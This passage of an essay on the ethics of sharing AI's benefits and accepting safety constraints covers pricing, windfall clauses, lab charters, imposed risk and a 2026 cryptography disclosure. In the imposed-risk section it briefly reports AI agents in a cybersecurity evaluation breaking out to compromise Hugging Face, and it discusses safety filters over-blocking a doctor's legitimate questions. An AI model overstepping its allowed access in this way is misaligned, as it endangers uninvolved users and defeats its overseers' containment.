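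Companies can share access by cutting prices, and governments can subsidise it. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. Over a year that came to at least a fifth of the average income in a low-income country. Netflix and Microsoft already charged less in poorer countries, but no leading AI company did. (One obstacle is that customers in rich countries can disguise their location to get the lower price.)

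Cheap access fits the arguments for sharing that start from people's needs, and the duty to do a great deal of good at little sacrifice. If the company gave the first clinic its triage model free, the clinic's patients would have adequate triage for as long as the gift lasted. But the more useful the model became, the more the clinic would lose when the gift ended, and the unconnected clinic couldn't use the model at all.

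A developer that publishes a model's weights avoids part of this problem, since nobody can take the copies back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts wider access for developing regions among the main benefits of open weights. It adds that these benefits don't settle whether a developer should release a particular model, because releasing it may also increase risks.

Money is the most flexible of the three. The unconnected clinic could spend it on a nurse, which may be what it needs most. Money also suits contributors' claims, since an underpaid labeller would rather receive her missing wages in cash than in chatbot credits. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats profit sharing partly as compensation for the labour and creativity behind training data. Dennis and colleagues describe a version in which a trust licenses people's data to AI developers and receives a percentage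 of the revenue, which would tie payment quite closely to contribution.

Somebody still has to decide who gets the money. If companies pay foreign governments, officials may steal it or spend it on their supporters. If companies pay individuals directly, they bypass governments that those individuals may have elected. Payments alone also don't change who has the power to cut off access, so a country could receive a generous sum and lose access to every American model a few months later.

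### Sharing under conditions of safety

Dennis and colleagues define benefit sharing as efforts to widen and speed up international access to AI's benefits. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Oxford, December 2025), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues define it more fully, as the fair distribution of AI's gains and opportunities "under conditions of safety". Their framework has three parts: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities.

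Giving everyone a dangerous model would be a bad way to share benefits on the first definition, and wouldn't be benefit sharing at all on the Oxford definition. The first definition seems clearer, because it lets us say that people who go without the model for safety's sake are losing something. For example, a hospital that can't use a powerful tool to find flaws in its own computers is worse off, even if withholding the tool is right.

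The Oxford group's practical proposals are more helpful on control, because countries that run part of a shared scheme are harder to cut off than countries that only receive from it. *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recommends that governments build a shared stock of open models and multilingual datasets, and that patent holders pool AI techniques as drug companies have pooled patents on some medicines. It also suggests that countries form coalitions around common needs, such as a steady electricity supply, rather than along the usual line between North and South.

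### Whether markets will share AI anyway

Dennis and colleagues raise five challenges that apply to every form of sharing. The most welcome, if true, is that sharing is unnecessary because AI spreads without it. Prices have fallen quickly, and people in more than 150 countries have downloaded freely available language models, such as Meta's Llama 2, hundreds of millions of times.

Markets reach people who can pay and have electricity. In 2023, only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sorts countries into five tiers by their capacity to use AI and finds that in the lowest two, expected returns are often too low to attract enough private investment. These countries would need funding from aid, philanthropy or their own tax revenue.

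Whether a duty to share benefits becomes redundant also depends on the ground for it. Nearly everyone can now buy a mobile phone, which largely resolves the complaint that poor people can't get one, but not a complaint about the wages of the people who assemble them. Similarly, if every clinic had cheap triage next year, that would satisfy the needs-based claim to triage but not the labellers' claim.

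The second challenge is that sharing may be intractable. Rich countries have long had a target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 OECD members exceeded it. Older schemes for benefit sharing have a poor record too. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) note in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that poorer countries provide genetic material for medical research but usually don't get the resulting products. People's reluctance to do their duty doesn't cancel it, but it is a reason to prefer schemes that one company or country can start without waiting for the rest.

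Sharing may also increase risks, because some people who gain access to a powerful model will misuse it, and poor countries may be least able to cope with the results. Developers can reduce this danger by keeping the model on their own computers and limiting what users can do. For the most dangerous models, this is the safest way to share access, but it also leaves recipients most dependent on the developers.

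The fourth challenge is geopolitical, because governments will be most reluctant to share AI when it matters most to their power. They share more readily when they expect something in return. For example, the US export bank helps foreign countries buy American AI, but it authorised less than $8 million for this between January 2020 and September 2023.

### Sharing as a means of pressure

The last of the five challenges is that powerful states can use sharing to pressure recipients. Dennis and colleagues describe two ways they can do this. A state can restrict a technology that would have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for something it wants. The withdrawn American offer to double a country's chip allowance closely resembled this. Or a state can share generously, wait until the other country relies on what it receives, and then threaten to stop.

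In the second case, a whole country faces the first clinic's predicament. A health ministry that received free triage for all its clinics might close its nursing course, and five years later the giver could ask for the country's vote at the United Nations in return for continuing the service.

As with the chip allowance, much depends on whether the recipient already had a claim to what is on offer, since nobody may charge for paying a debt. Conditions that protect third parties are different. A pharmacist may keep morphine in a locked cupboard even from patients entitled to it, and a company may likewise stop a clinic from reselling its access to hackers. (Governments may also offer benefits in exchange for safety commitments, as *Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends to the United States, but then the benefits are the price of a bargain.)

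### A windfall divided among the poorest

Most discussions of sharing mention no amounts. An exception is the proposal of O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, that AI companies should promise, before they earn extremely large profits, to give away part of them. The amount rises in steps, as an income tax does, and depends on how large the company's profits are relative to the output of the whole world:

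- On profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, the company owes nothing.
- On the part between 0.1 and 1 per cent, it owes 1 per cent.
- On the part between 1 and 10 per cent, it owes 20 per cent.
- On anything above 10 per cent, it owes half.

Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year, roughly its present level, and one AI company makes a profit of $200 billion, which would put it among the world's most profitable companies. The first $120 billion is exempt, so the company owes 1 per cent of the remaining $80 billion, or $800 million.

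About one person in ten lives on the equivalent of less than $3 a day, according to figures that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite. That is about 800 million people, so each would get one dollar for the year. Larger profits give these results:

| Company's yearly profit | Share of world output | Amount owed | Per person in extreme poverty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 billion | 0.08% | Nothing | Nothing |
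| $200 billion | 0.17% | $0.8 billion | $1 |
| $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion | $13.50 |
| $3 trillion | 2.5% | $370.8 billion | About $464 |

The payment in the last row would change lives, since it comes to about $1.27 a day for people who now live on less than $3. But one company would have to earn fifteen times the profit in the example, and the clause yields very little until profits pass 1 per cent of world output. It is insurance against an extraordinary future, as O'Keefe and colleagues present it. Anyone who thinks AI companies already owe the poor something substantial needs a different rule.

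Even under a stricter rule, one company's present profits would be too small to solve extreme poverty. If the company in the example gave away a tenth of its profit, each person would get $25. If it gave away all of it, each would get $250, or 68 cents a day. If the rich countries have a combined income of about $60 trillion, meeting their old aid target would raise $420 billion a year, more than the clause would take from a company that earned $3 trillion.

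Dividing the money equally also makes small sums look less useful than they are. $800 million would give 800 million people a dollar each, but at $20,000 a clinic it would connect 40,000 clinics.

Oddly, the schedule treats each company separately. Ten companies that each earned $120 billion would owe nothing, while one company that earned the same total would owe $10.8 billion. This makes sense if the worry is that a single firm will capture much of the world's income, but less sense if the aim is to help the poor, whose needs don't depend on how many companies earned the money.

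The proposal's best idea is to have companies promise to share a windfall before they earn it. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year, but the expected cost in 2019 was only about $649 million, because the windfall was so unlikely and distant. They compare this to share options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when one valuation put the company at $100 million, and they eventually brought him over $5.3 billion before tax. A promise can be cheap before a windfall even if it would be ruinous to make afterwards. So as a lab becomes more likely to earn such profits, the promise becomes more expensive and the lab less willing to sign.

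### Who should pay

Three answers to the question of who should pay are familiar from disputes about climate change: those who caused the problem, those who benefited from it, or those who can best afford to.

The first answer works well where a company has wronged someone. A lab whose contractors underpay labellers should pay them the difference, and a company that cut off the first clinic without notice should pay for the disruption. But no AI company caused the unconnected clinic's poverty, so on this answer alone the companies would owe it nothing.

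A duty to share benefits might instead rest on the risks that AI companies impose on everyone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) mentions the argument that since all people bear some of the risk from AI development, all should share its benefits. This argument covers both clinics equally, but the natural response to a risk is to reduce it, or to compensate people if the harm occurs. A man who drives too fast through a village owes it to the villagers to slow down, and he can't make up for speeding by giving them part of his salary.

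Assigning the duty to those who benefited would spread it beyond AI developers to their suppliers and customers, including the doctor at the first clinic. Some leading developers were reportedly losing money in 2024, while their chip suppliers made large profits. A London insurer that uses a model to halve its paperwork may gain more from it than the developer does. This principle also doesn't easily explain why someone who gains innocently should owe anything, unless the gain came from someone else's effort or loss.

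The third answer, ability to pay, fits urgent need best. If patients are dying in a queue, those who can help most easily should help, whoever caused the queue. But this principle has little to do with AI. Norway has no leading lab but has an enormous oil fund, so it would owe the unconnected clinic more than a lab that loses money would.

Different duties can rest on different principles. Duties to people whom a company has wronged should depend on who caused the harm, and duties based on need should depend on who is able to help. Benefit seems most useful for choosing among those who are able, so Nvidia should be asked to help before an equally rich perfume maker. Young's criteria for sharing responsibility combine benefit with power in a similar way. Companies and governments are also able to do different things. Only a company can offer its own model at a low price, and only governments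 can raise hundreds of billions of dollars, so it would be a mistake to ask either to do the other's work.

This leaves most of the burden with states, which fits the human rights tradition. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that people first understood the duties in the Universal Declaration to fall mainly on states, and that there is room to doubt whether technologists must fulfill them.

### Whether paying tax is enough

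A company could therefore say that it has done its part by paying its taxes. This argument has considerable merit, because voters can remove a government that spends badly, whereas a company's directors would be deciding, with other people's money, which of the world's poor to help. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall than their clause.

The reply assumes that the company pays and that the money reaches the people with a claim to it. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, point out that multinational companies can transfer their digital assets to affiliates in low-tax countries, and the countries where their customers live then lose revenue. They propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies count to measure use. At a 10 per cent rate, a company that bills a customer in Nairobi one dollar for tokens would pay the Kenyan government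 ten cents.

A token tax would help countries that use a lot of foreign AI, but it would raise almost nothing in places where few people use AI, including the area where the unconnected clinic is. Companies might also pass the tax on to their customers, and Irwin and colleagues say economists still need to work out how much of it customers would pay.

Suppose a lab pays every dollar it owes and its government spends the money at home. The philosopher Liam Murphy has argued that people need to do only their own share of what everyone together ought to do, even when others don't do theirs. On his view, the lab could say that its government is at fault. But if two people walk past a pond where two children are drowning and one person walks away, the other should surely pull out both children if she can do it safely.

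The case of the child drowning in a pond suggests that a lab must sometimes do more than its share when lives are at stake and the cost to it is low. Free triage for the poorest clinics could meet both conditions, but giving away half the lab's profits because Congress won't raise the aid budget would cost too much to meet the second.

Paying taxes doesn't settle a company's debts to particular people. A restaurant that has paid its taxes still has to pay the fishmonger. If a lab owes its labellers back pay, or owes the second clinic something for its records, it owes that money on top of its taxes.

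### Whether a charter is a promise

Some companies have said publicly that they will share the benefits of AI. OpenAI's 2018 charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle and says the company's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. Google DeepMind describes its mission as ensuring that AI benefits everyone. If these statements are promises, outsiders could hold the companies to them without first settling the arguments about justice.

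An ordinary promise has definite content and is made to someone who can insist on it or waive it. If Ann promises Ben a lift to the airport on Friday, Ben can complain if she doesn't turn up, or tell her beforehand not to bother. OpenAI's charter is much vaguer. The company could say that a free version of ChatGPT already distributes benefits broadly, and nobody has the authority to correct it, or to release it from its commitment, on behalf of humanity.

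People can still have a complaint when a company encourages them to rely on it and then lets them down. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains the wrong of breaking a promise in roughly this way. So it matters who relied on the charter. An engineer who believed the charter and turned down a better-paid job as a result could fairly object if OpenAI ignored it, as could someone who gave money to the original non-profit. Perhaps a government could too, if it regulated the company lightly because it believed the charter. The doctor at the clinic has probably never heard of the charter, and so probably has no complaint of this kind.

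OpenAI once made a firmer commitment by capping its investors' returns and promising any profit above the cap to a non-profit. Dennis and colleagues cite reports from 2024 that the company planned to abandon this model to attract investors, and it restructured without the cap in October 2025. A commitment that a company can drop when it becomes expensive gives outsiders little assurance. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which allows its directors to balance shareholders' interests against the good of humanity but doesn't require them to give away profits above any level.

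If an AI lab's charter describes wide benefit as its purpose but the lab doesn't share the benefits of its work, the charter is better evidence of hypocrisy than of a duty to share. Such a lab can hardly say that sharing is none of its business. But most of the duties that people hope to find in charters would have to apply equally to a lab without one. Otherwise, a company could avoid them by not writing a charter.

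### Gifts and debts

In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation committed $200 million over four years to health, education and economic mobility. The largest part is for health in low- and middle-income countries, where about 4.6 billion people lack essential services. Among other things, researchers will use Claude to look for treatments for HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer and kills about 350,000 people a year, 90% of them in those countries. Other projects include literacy apps for Africa and India, and career guidance for Americans.

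The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are betting $200 million* notes that the sum is four times as large as OpenAI's deal with the foundation in January. Anthropic is providing only part of it. According to Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are teaming up*, the foundation brings the grants and designs the programmes, while Anthropic contributes usage credits and its technical staff's time. The credits presumably cost the company less than their listed price.

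The partnership would not settle a specific claim that someone has on Anthropic. It could save thousands of lives without paying a labeller what a contractor should have paid her. Similarly, a man who owes his neighbour £50 and brings her a £50 hamper has been kind, but he still owes her the money, which she might have preferred to spend on her gas bill. Wiaterek and Snoeij make a related complaint about the phrase "benefit sharing", which they think obscures where the profits came from.

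The partnership fares better when judged as beneficence, because a duty to help people usually leaves the helper free to choose whom to help and how. Anthropic says that it wants to extend AI's benefits "in areas where markets alone will not", which is a sensible way to choose. A company can fulfill this kind of duty by making gifts, so it would be wrong to dismiss the partnership as mere charity. It is harder to say whether the partnership gives enough. The two partners together contribute $50 million a year, or about a cent for each person without essential health services, but a single good vaccine could do far more good than that figure suggests.

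Recipients of gifts also have little say over their quality. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found that no major funder of important AI systems in poorer countries requires independent evaluation as a condition of its support. If a literacy app teaches children badly, the giver may never find out, and the parents have nobody to hold to account. A giver that believed it owed people the app would have more reason to check whether it works.

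The United Nations has proposed something closer to a standing obligation. In February 2026 its Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global fund of $3 billion to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing power. He described the target as less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue (UN Geneva, 2026), which is true of the largest companies. The fund would be fifteen times the size of the Anthropic and Gates commitment. The advisers who first proposed it wanted to guarantee every country a minimum capacity, and a scheme designed to satisfy a claim based on need would do the same.

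The UN report on how to pay for sharing AI's benefits covers only voluntary options. The progress page for the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* lists the submission of that report as the completed milestone. The signatories of COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, from the 2026 UN climate conference, want all countries to share AI's benefits in dealing with climate change, but they state that the pledge's objectives create "no new obligations".

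Many governments want more than this. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that South Korea's president proposed a global AI hub at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 so that no country would miss AI's basic benefits. Pakistan supported slowing the most advanced AI but warned that this must not become "a new form of gatekeeping".

A gift can come close to what a duty would require even if the giver doesn't see it as a duty. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give the example of the modern three-point seat belt, which Nils Bohlin invented as an engineer at Volvo in 1959. Volvo let every other carmaker use the patent for free. Nobody had to apply or stay on good terms with the company, and the permission didn't run out after four years. The datasets and benchmarks that Anthropic and the Gates Foundation plan to publish will be a little like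 that patent, but the usage credits won't be, because a clinic that comes to depend on them will have to ask for more.

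## Whether states and labs must accept safety constraints for the sake of outsiders

A duty to accept safety constraints has wider support than a duty to share benefits, because people who deny that companies owe strangers a share of anything usually accept that companies mustn't endanger them. Volvo could perhaps have kept its seat belt patent to itself without wronging anyone, but it would have wronged people by selling cars without working brakes. Nagel holds that everyone has rights against violence, wherever they live, and Nozick's libertarians forbid harm to other people's bodies and property. The difficulty is that AI companies have so far mostly exposed people abroad to risks, and have harmed few of them in the way a car without brakes would.

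### The argument from imposed risk

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever exposes others to a serious risk without their consent owes them reasonable care, a warning if it would help them, and a justification for running the risk at all.
2. Labs that build and release the most capable models expose people in other countries to serious risks, and so do governments that could restrain these labs but don't.
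3. Most of those people haven't consented.
4. So the labs and their governments owe them care, warning and a justification.

The first premise doesn't require actual harm. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the stranger never finds out. The man has plainly wronged the stranger without harming anyone.

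Shared infrastructure matters to the second premise because it carries risks from one country to another. Clinics, banks and ministries on different continents run the same software and protect their messages with the same cryptography, so a model that finds a flaw in one system has often found it in thousands. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the risks for all organisations. Other dangers can spread without shared infrastructure, such as a disease designed with a model's help, which would also reach a clinic that has no internet.

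A lab may share responsibility for an attack on a hospital even when hackers carry it out. People who deliberately misuse a tool bear most of the blame, and nobody holds a kitchen shop responsible for stabbings, but a shop that sells explosives without asking questions is in a different position. Sometimes there is also no hacker involved. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers all over the world share models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent this.

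OpenAI's test clearly imposed a risk on the platform's users, since the danger came from the test and they had never agreed to take part. A developer in Nairobi who kept her work on the platform had the same grounds for complaint as one in San Francisco. OpenAI owed both of them a properly contained test, prompt notice of the break-in and an explanation of why the test was worth running. It would owe the Nairobi developer these things even if she had never bought anything from OpenAI and her country had no trade with the United States.

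Labs also say that if they don't build a dangerous system, somebody else soon will. At most, this excuses the risk that would exist anyway. It doesn't excuse the risk from OpenAI's test, because nobody else was about to run that test.

The first clinic accepted the company's terms of service, and so perhaps accepted the risk of outages and wrong answers. It didn't accept the risk that a stranger would use the same model to attack the hospital where it sends its most serious cases, and the clinic's patients didn't accept any of these risks. No lab could ask eight billion people for consent one by one, but governments could consent on their behalf if asked.

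### Tiny and uncertain risks

Everyone exposes other people to some risk, by driving to work or cooking with gas. If each person could veto every risk to herself, nobody could do either. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests that a person may be exposed to a risk if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. For example, delivery vans and ambulances put a pedestrian at risk, but she also depends on them. The legal scholar George Fletcher also compared the risks people impose on one another, arguing in 1972 that drivers expose one another to roughly equal risks, but a pilot exposes the people under his flight path to a risk that they don't impose on him.

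AI development is more like flying, because the clinic can do nothing that endangers people in San Francisco. By Hansson's test, the first clinic may benefit enough from its triage model to make its share of the risk fair, while the second bears the risk of an engineered disease and gets no benefit. This partly supports the idea that people who share the risks of AI should share its benefits, though benefits can help justify only the risk that remains after a lab has taken precautions.

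A lab that imposes a very small risk on everybody should judge it by the total expected deaths rather than by the danger to each person. Suppose AI development gives each person on earth an extra one-in-a-million chance of dying each year. For any one person, that is about as dangerous as driving a few hundred kilometres, and she could hardly complain about it. Across eight billion people, it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year.

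In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million or less. Each component of a reactor might have that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. With a thousand such components in each of a hundred reactors, the engineers would run that risk a million times in ten days. A model with hundreds of millions of users raises the same problem, because a safeguard that fails once in a million requests will fail many times a day.

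Other risks are uncertain rather than small. Insurers can work out the chance of a road death from past accidents, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. It is a mistake to treat a risk as zero because nobody can measure it, or to stop whenever somebody can describe a disaster. A shipping company that doesn't know whether its cargo might explode should find out before the ship docks, and its ignorance is no defence if it could have checked. Similarly, a lab that is uncertain about a risk first owes people an investigation, provided that the investigation isn't itself reckless, as OpenAI's was in July. After that, the worse the possible outcome, the less certain the evidence needs to be before the lab must act.

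### Harm across a border

International law has long contained a version of this argument for states. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, drifted into Washington State and damaged crops and trees. An international tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country. The tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of the injury.

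The *Corfu Channel* case is closer to some of the problems AI raises. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice didn't find that Albania had laid the mines, but held it responsible because it must have known about them and didn't warn the ships. A state can therefore owe others a warning about a danger it didn't create.

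The Trail decision is a poor guide to dangers that haven't yet caused harm, since it requires clear evidence of injury. The UN's International Law Commission addressed such dangers in non-binding articles in 2001. They cover activities with a high probability of significant harm abroad or a low probability of disaster. Under the articles, a government should assess such an activity before authorising it, notify the countries likely to be harmed and consult them about prevention. If they can't agree, the government may still authorise the activity, but it must take those countries' interests into account.

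The articles apply only to harm through physical consequences, so the theft of a hospital's records in a hack would probably fall outside them. That limit may make sense in law, but it matters little morally, because a patient who dies because hackers wiped the hospital's records has as strong a complaint as one who dies from a neighbouring country's smoke.

In *The case for global governance of AI*, Coeckelbergh (2024) argues that because AI's effects cross borders, national rules can't fully meet the responsibility to control its risks, and good rules in Europe don't help people who live elsewhere. Some defenders of global governance add that without it, states will cut their standards to keep up with each other. Coeckelbergh thinks the moral case for global governance holds even if states don't do this.

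He is right about that, but the race still affects what a government has to accept. American officials could argue that if they slow their own labs, a less careful rival will take the lead and put everyone in more danger. If true, this is a reason not to give up a lead unilaterally, but it doesn't justify running uncontained tests or leaving victims uninformed, because neither constraint burdens a country much. A government probably has a duty to accept more burdensome constraints, such as a limit on how capable a model may be, only if its rivals accept them too and each can check on the others. But it has to be willing to negotiate such an agreement, or it can't use its rivals as a reason to refuse.

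### Governments as trustees for foreigners

The Israeli legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti thinks governments owe foreigners more than protection from harm. In "Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity" (2013), he says states used to resemble the owners of large, separate mansions and now resemble some two hundred families in one crowded block of flats. What one family does in its kitchen affects the neighbours, who had no say in it.

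Benvenisti argues that governments are trustees for humanity as well as for their own citizens. His first reason is that people can't govern themselves if foreign governments make many of the decisions that shape their lives. His second is that all human beings are moral equals. His third is that a state's exclusive control of its territory is part of a worldwide system that divides up the earth, so it needs a justification that the people it excludes could accept. He derives modest duties from this. A government should consider how its decisions affect foreigners, give them a hearing and explain its reasons. It may usually put its own citizens first, but it should accommodate foreigners when its citizens lose nothing by it.

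The obvious objection is that a government works for the people who elect it. Jack Goldsmith, an American legal scholar, has argued that democratic institutions exist to make governments serve their own voters, which leaves little room for duties to everyone else. On this view, an official who makes Americans worse off by slowing an American lab to protect Malawians from a risk is giving away benefits that belong to Americans.

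People can't authorise an agent to do what they have no right to do themselves. A lawyer owes his client loyalty, but she can't instruct him to poison her opponent's well. If Americans may not endanger Malawians for profit, then even if they all vote for it, their government may not do it for them.

This reply covers serious risks, but it doesn't show that a government must listen to foreigners about every decision that affects them. To show that, Benvenisti needs his more contested claims about sovereignty. There is also a practical reason to listen, since officials easily underestimate harm to people who can't complain to them. The French hospital whose security team lost access in June, for example, could have given Washington useful information.

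Trusteeship also has a bad history, since colonial powers claimed to govern in trust for their subjects. Benvenisti answers that the law imposes duties on trustees because nobody should trust them without checks, so foreigners need an outside body to supervise the governments. Without one, they must rely on a government's own claim that it considered them.

### What other countries were owed in December 2026

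On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries "in recent months", while testing unreleased models. Both companies promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses don't affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers as well, and don't immediately threaten the public.

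Three days earlier, US agencies had announced such discoveries by AI companies and urged a faster move to the new standards. The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and that it referred questions about who had made the discovery, and why the details were secret, to the US National Security Agency (NSA). *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* (2026) reports that Germany's cybersecurity office also recommends a fast switch.

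The labs didn't create the weaknesses, which have always existed in the underlying mathematics, just as Albania may not have laid the mines. But once the labs and the US government knew of a danger to people abroad, they had a duty to warn those people. The open question is how much they had to tell them, and how soon.

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government told other countries nothing for two days, until Swedish monitors detected the radiation. That silence was indefensible, because nobody could have used a warning to cause more fallout. A description of a cryptographic weakness, however, can help an attacker, so the labs were right to keep their methods secret. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) did describe new attacks in July, on the digital signature scheme HAWK and on a reduced version of a widely used cipher, but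 publishing them exposed nobody because neither attack affected any system in use.

Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell those who can fix it before they tell the public. This custom partly justifies reporting a flaw to the US government, since a US agency sets cryptographic standards that much of the world follows. But US officials cannot update the computers of a ministry in Nairobi. Every government that runs its own systems has to fix the flaw there, so the same custom supports telling those governments before the public.

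The NSA is also an awkward recipient because it both protects American networks and spies on foreign ones, and a secret weakness in everybody's cryptography is useful for both jobs. No public evidence shows that it exploited this one, but foreigners have good reason to mind its head start, and they can't find out how long it lasted because the dates are secret.

Delay may also do damage that a later warning can't undo. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the NSA's notice, which states that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt when they can. If the clinic sends a patient's HIV result to a laboratory today and somebody stores a copy, new cryptography next year won't protect that copy.

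A warning to everyone need not have revealed how the attack worked. The advice to "move to the new standards now" helps defenders and tells attackers little, and American agencies said roughly that on 2 December. Other governments had a claim to that warning at about the time the United States began to act on the discovery. Foreign agencies that had systems to fix and could keep a secret also had a claim to know which algorithms were affected, but nobody had a claim to the attack method.

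The best argument for waiting longer is that attackers learn from even a vague warning that there is something to find. That could justify some weeks of silence while officials checked the result and made a plan. It is a weak argument for waiting many months, because the labs themselves point out that American companies aren't the only ones doing such research. Other governments have little to complain about if they waited two weeks, but they have a serious grievance if they waited half a year while the United States secured its own systems.

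Outsiders can't yet tell which it was. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that those who know the details are apparently sworn to secrecy, so the public has to work from "breadcrumbs". Clark and Roussi (2026) report in *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus* that European officials fear they will have to rely on US intelligence agencies to tell them whether their own infrastructure is secure. Keeping the method secret doesn't require this. Cryptographers from several countries could examine the findings under the same confidentiality, so Europeans would at least be relying on people they had chosen.

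Even a prompt warning protects some people much better than others. About 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and people whose devices update automatically will get the rest without doing anything. The clinic's tablet is seven years old and its manufacturer stopped updating it long ago, so a new tablet would help the clinic more than an earlier announcement. *La Maison-Blanche se prépare à une crise systémique du chiffrement* (Bloj, 2026) reports that eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, say they are working to help organisations and governments change to post-quantum protection.

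### Safeguards as the price of access

The first premise of the argument from imposed risk applies to everyone, including the people who receive AI. Suppose the company offers the clinic a more capable model, provided the clinic checks who logs in, records use and never lends out its account. If the clinic's carelessness lets a criminal use the account to attack a bank, the clinic has exposed the bank's customers to a risk without their consent.

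The clinic would owe these safeguards to other people even if it had built the model itself, just as a woman who builds her own car still has to fit brakes, so they aren't really something it gives in exchange for access. This suggests testing any condition of access by asking whether the recipient would owe it to third parties anyway. A rule against lending accounts passes this test, but a rule that the clinic must buy its computers from American firms fails. A demand that a country copy American export policy passes only in part, because the country may have a duty not to transfer chips to an army that would misuse them but has no duty to adopt the whole policy.

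A recipient may have a duty to adopt a safeguard it cannot afford. If secure data centres need guards and equipment that only rich countries can pay for, a uniform standard will in effect exclude poor countries. In that case, those who insist on the standard and are safer because of it should help pay for it.

Some safeguards also involve a choice about whose needs count. Suppose the clinic serves a farming district where many patients arrive with pesticide poisoning. Some common pesticides are chemically related to nerve agents, so a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents may also block the doctor's questions about her patients. Its designers in California may never notice, because pesticide poisoning is rare where they live. The filter could still be right on balance, but its designers can't know that until they have heard from someone like the doctor. If users must simply accept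 the filter as a condition of access, the designers have no reason to ask.

### The bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The usual model for exchanging access for safety commitments is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which about 190 countries have joined. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let international inspectors check their civilian nuclear material. In return, they received a recognised right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of help with it. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep theirs. All parties agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but those five countries still have thousands of warheads.

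India never signed the treaty, and its politicians have called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". Its history illustrates both sides of the dispute. In 1974 it exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, which is what safeguards are meant to prevent. But the United States had promised in 1963 to fuel an Indian power station at Tarapur for thirty years. In 1978, after India had built the station on those terms, Congress made new exports conditional on inspection of all a country's nuclear sites, and American fuel shipments later stopped.

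Critics of such bargains say that those who didn't write the rules are merely pressured to obey them. This criticism combines several complaints. Not having written a rule is a weak reason for a country to break it. A tenant who wasn't consulted about a ban on barbecues still shouldn't light one on a wooden balcony. The complaint that refusing would do a country too much harm is stronger, but that pressure doesn't make the rule bad. Most countries without nuclear weapons are safer because their neighbours don't have them either. The most damaging complaint is that those who wrote the rules exempt themselves.

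In an AI version of the treaty, that complaint would be even stronger. A promise not to build nuclear weapons was worth something in 1968, since several countries could have built them. Most countries that want access to AI today couldn't build a frontier model, so they would give up little by promising not to, and the world would gain little. Their promises to prevent misuse are more valuable. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a leading American lab, and no promise by a recipient country would have stopped them. Commitments from the countries where the frontier labs are would protect people most.

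A fair bargain would therefore bind the suppliers first. From the day the agreement takes effect, rather than after long negotiations, they would accept inspection of their own labs, report their own accidents and follow any limit they ask of others. They would also promise not to change the terms of access without notice, which would have helped at the Tarapur nuclear plant in India.

The nuclear comparison has other limits. Inspectors can account for uranium by weighing it, but they can't track copies of a model this way. A nuclear power station also can't be used as a bomb, whereas the same model can find a hospital's security flaws for its defenders or for a gang. Both differences make an AI agreement harder to enforce, but not less fair.

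### A say in the rules

Recipients and bystanders who have to live with safety rules may want to help write them. Coeckelbergh wants poorer countries to help create global AI governance, which he accepts could become an unjust regime run by the powerful. He answers the worry that cultures disagree too much by saying that people share many needs and values, and that ethical guidelines from around the world look surprisingly similar. That is no doubt true, but agreement that AI should be safe and fair doesn't settle how many of the doctor's questions a filter may block.

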